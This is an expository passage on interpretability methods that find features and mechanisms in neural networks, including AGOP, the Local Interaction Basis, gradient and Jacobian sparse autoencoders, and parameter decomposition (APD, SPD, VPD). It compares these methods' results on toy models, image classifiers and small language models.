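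Part of the agreement between $W_l^\top W_l$ and $G_l$ follows from the chain rule, which gives $G_l = W_l^\top M W_l$, where $M$ depends on the gradients just after the weights. Any direction that $W_l$ maps to zero is therefore mapped to zero by both matrices. The ansatz holds exactly with $\alpha = 1/2$ if $M$ is proportional to $W_l W_l^\top$. A theory of the ansatz has to explain why training would bring $M$ close to that form.

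One can compute the AGOP for any differentiable model. A recursive feature machine fits a kernel model, uses that model's AGOP to amplify the inputs with large gradients, and repeats. *Emergence in non-neural models* used the AGOP to study grokking on modular arithmetic without a neural network. In this literature, "feature" often means an input coordinate. For example, *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) interprets each diagonal entry of the AGOP as the average squared gradient for one "input feature".

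For the network that names red and blue eggs and cubes, the AGOP has the same kind of tie as Lin's kernel. Suppose the next layer scores the four answers as $c+s$, $c-s$, $-c+s$ and $-c-s$, where $c$ is colour and $s$ is shape. Colour and shape then both have eigenvalue 4, while furriness and anything else the scores don't use have eigenvalue 0. The AGOP therefore separates the plane of colour and shape from the unused properties, but it doesn't distinguish the colour and shape axes from the two diagonals that run through the object types.

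The AGOP also can't return more directions than the layer has neurons. In the toy model that stores five features as a pentagon in two dimensions, the AGOP of the hidden layer has only two orthogonal eigenvectors. If the five features are equally common and important, the eigenvalues are also equal, and the matrix can't be used to locate the pentagon's corners. The AGOP doesn't require a list of features because it measures a direction's importance by how sensitive the chosen outputs are to it on the chosen dataset. This is enough to rank directions but not to interpret them.

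### Aligning each layer with the next

The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) adds a further requirement, that the features in one layer should affect few features in the next. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, compute it in three steps:

1. Run PCA on each layer's activations, drop the directions that hardly vary, and rescale the rest to equal variance.
2. Working backwards from the last layer, compute the Jacobian from each layer to the features already found in the next one, on every input, and stack these matrices.
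3. Rotate the activations onto the stacked matrix's right singular vectors, drop those with almost no effect on the next layer, and scale the others by their effect.

The singular vectors in the last step are the eigenvectors of an AGOP that uses the next layer's features in place of the network's outputs. This rotation gives the sparsest possible connections for a single input, but the researchers call it a guess for a whole dataset. They also assume that a layer has no more features than dimensions, which rules out superposition.

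On small networks, LIB was better than PCA at discarding directions that later layers don't use. In the middle layer of five modular-addition transformers, PCA kept about 14 irrelevant directions in total and LIB kept 3. But LIB's directions were not consistently closer than PCA's to single Fourier frequencies. LIB needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP layer in only three.

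The clearest gain came from small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. In each layer, LIB found one direction that separated animals from vehicles. In the final layer, this direction alone had an AUC of 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the full output, whereas PCA spread the distinction over several directions. The animal-or-vehicle label explained only 54% of the direction's variance, so Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether the direction might have a second function by replacing its value on each image with the average for the correct category. The classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which suggests that the rest of the variance was mostly noise.

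LIB did not do the same for language models. In GPT-2, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others were no easier to interpret than PCA's. With either set of directions, the researchers could remove 80 to 95% of the connections before the loss rose by 0.1, and LIB's advantage was small and noisy. They suspect that language models have more features than dimensions, contrary to LIB's assumption. The Jacobian could still identify the directions a layer uses, but no rotation would then give each feature its own axis.

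### Adding gradients to sparse autoencoders

An SAE can have more latents than the layer has neurons, but its usual objective does not depend on later layers. An ordinary TopK SAE may drop a weakly active latent that has a large effect on the output. The gradient SAE in *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) also uses the gradient to select which $k$ latents to keep. At the same sparsity, its reconstructions preserved the network's performance better, and its latents were on average more effective for steering.

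This addresses one complaint about SAEs, that some of their latents represent structure the network never uses. It doesn't remove the bias toward sparse sums, and better steering is only indirect evidence that the latents are the units the network computes with.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* instead changes the SAE training loss. It trains one SAE on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, and adds a loss term that pushes the entries of the Jacobian between their latents towards zero. Each SAE has only $k$ active latents per token, so at most $k^2$ of these entries can be non-zero, or 1,024 if $k$ is 32.

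Sparse connections don't always identify a unique dictionary. Suppose an MLP layer copies colour and shape. If its input and output dictionaries both consist of red, blue, egg and cube, each active latent connects only to its counterpart. The same is true if both consist of the four object types, such as red cube. The Jacobian term therefore doesn't favour separate properties over combinations, and the choice depends on the number of latents allowed to be active.

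### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, because training stores whatever the network has learned there. It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector $\theta$ and writes it as a sum of components:

$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) looks for components that add up to the network's original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any input. The paper calls components that meet these conditions mechanisms. For example, one component might contain all the weights that store the fact that the sky is blue, even if they are spread over several layers. The method assumes that the best account of the network is the shortest one, a principle called minimum description length.

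This also suggests defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat or car" would not count as a feature unless the network had a mechanism dedicated to that combination. This definition avoids two problems with those that Elhage and colleagues considered, because it doesn't depend on what people understand or on what a larger network would do.

The January 2025 version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the top $k$ components and trains them to reproduce the original output. A separate penalty favours low-rank matrices, which read from few independent directions. APD takes a lot of compute and memory because every component is as large as the whole network, and it works only if $k$ is close to the right number.

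*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD) builds each weight matrix from rank-one pieces, each of which reads along one direction $v_c$ and writes along another, $u_c$. A small trained function predicts each piece's importance $g_c$ on the current input, from 0 to 1. SPD then runs the network with

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

where each $m_c$ is random within its range. The output has to stay the same, so a piece can have an importance of zero only if the network works with any fraction of it removed. A penalty pushes the importances down.

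Both methods were tested on small networks for which the researchers had a proposed answer:

| Test | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model, 5 features in 2 dimensions | Similarity 0.998, length 0.89 of the original | Similarity 1.000, length 0.99 |
| Toy model, 40 features in 10 dimensions | Similarity 0.996, length 0.94 | Similarity 1.000, length 1.01 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions, with an extra layer that copies its input | Failed | Five pieces for the features and two for the copying layer |
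| 100 functions computed by 50 neurons: input weights | 100 components, one per function | 100 components, one per function |
| The same network: output weights | 100 components | One component of rank 50 |

The last row shows that knowing the task is not enough to know the mechanisms. SPD's developers were originally unsure whether the output weights held a separate mechanism for each function or a single one that passes everything on. They now think APD was wrong because of a poor choice of $k$. But SPD's answer also depends on a setting. When they set the importance penalty too high, the single component split into roughly one piece per function. The reconstruction error also rose, which gave them a reason to reject that result.

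### A decomposed language model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended SPD to small transformers. It also describes an alternative by Chrisman and colleagues, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition. This method looks for directions in the weights that can reconstruct each example's gradient, whereas SPD reconstructs the weights themselves.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then decomposed all of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model except the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), removes supposedly unimportant pieces at random and searches for the removals that do the most damage. It also penalizes how often a piece is important. Without this penalty, one piece sometimes seemed to serve two unrelated purposes, depending on the sign of its input.

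VPD could use up to 38,912 pieces but used about 10,000, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. Many were easy to interpret, such as one in an attention layer that responds to the word "it". Most pieces in the attention layers spanned several heads, which earlier methods had struggled to handle. Removing one such piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most others changed it very little.

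VPD was more faithful to the network than transcoders in one respect. Transcoders trained on the model's final output did well when tested on the same kind of input they were trained on, but they damaged the model's predictions 3 to 20 times more when tested on a different kind. VPD did about equally well on both, probably because its pieces are parts of the original weights rather than a substitute that can learn to compensate for errors.

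The decomposition is far from complete. Using only the pieces that VPD marked as important raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Damaging removals found by a 20-step search changed the model's predictions moderately, with a divergence of 0.83, but those found by a 320-step search raised the divergence to 40. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because a thorough search can exploit noise in circuits that hardly matter, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

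The researchers also edited one piece, which was active on text emoticons, to make the model complete them with "o". The edit worked, but a conventional fine-tuning method using 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. They also say they picked a favourable case.

### A stable number of pieces, but not a stable list

In parameter decomposition, requiring the components to sum to the original weights is not enough to prevent feature splitting. Braun and colleagues argued that it was, because extra components would stop the sum from matching. But one could invent a separate component for every training example and a final one to make up the difference, which would satisfy the requirement and explain nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues use this case to show why removing unimportant components, in any combination, must also leave the output intact. The invented components would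 fail that test because they would interfere with each other's examples.

The number of pieces stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers varied VPD's capacity eightfold, whereas transcoders used almost all the latents they were given. This is good evidence against runaway splitting. In a second comparison, only 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% for a pair of transcoders. This evidence is weaker because a match required a cosine similarity above 0.5, and VPD's pieces often have no match that close even between runs of the same size.

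Across random seeds, the write directions of VPD's pieces had an average similarity of 0.48 to their closest match, and the read directions 0.52. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81, and cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61. When trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, they scored 0.44 and 0.35 respectively. The training objective may therefore explain part of the low agreement, but repeating the VPD run would still produce a similar number of pieces, many of them different from the first set.

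### What the weights leave open

The eggs and cubes show how the search for a short description makes its own choice of features. The matrix that turns colour and shape into scores for red cube, red egg, blue cube and blue egg can be split in two ways:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\\-1&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\-1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\\1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\-1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

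In the first split, the pieces read colour and shape, and every image needs both. In the second, they read $c+s$ and $c-s$, and every image needs only one. For a red cube, for example, $c-s$ is zero, so the network doesn't need the piece that reads it. The penalty on importance therefore favours the second split, much as an SAE's penalty favoured object types over properties. This result also depends on the data. If the images included colours between red and blue, most of them would need both pieces in either split, and the second split would lose most of its advantage.

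Researchers therefore choose a measure of simplicity and a dataset instead of a list of features. This is still progress, because they can test the result by removing pieces of the real network. Parameter decomposition also doesn't require a single list of features for a whole layer. If another matrix used only colour, its pieces could read colour while the matrix above still read the diagonals.

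Simplicity is hard to define. Braun and colleagues note that the rank of a matrix depends on how the network is divided into layers, so the same computation can look simple in one network and complicated in another. Bushnaq and colleagues say that a short description of the weights is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation, and that nobody has a general measure of how simple a component is. The method also depends on different parts of the network being active at different times. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concedes that the method would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer that are all active on every token.

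Bushnaq and colleagues also doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. Neural networks may be easy to train partly because many settings of their weights work equally well, and there might likewise be many equally good ways to divide a network into components. Two runs could then produce different decompositions without either being wrong, and a better optimiser would not remove the difference.
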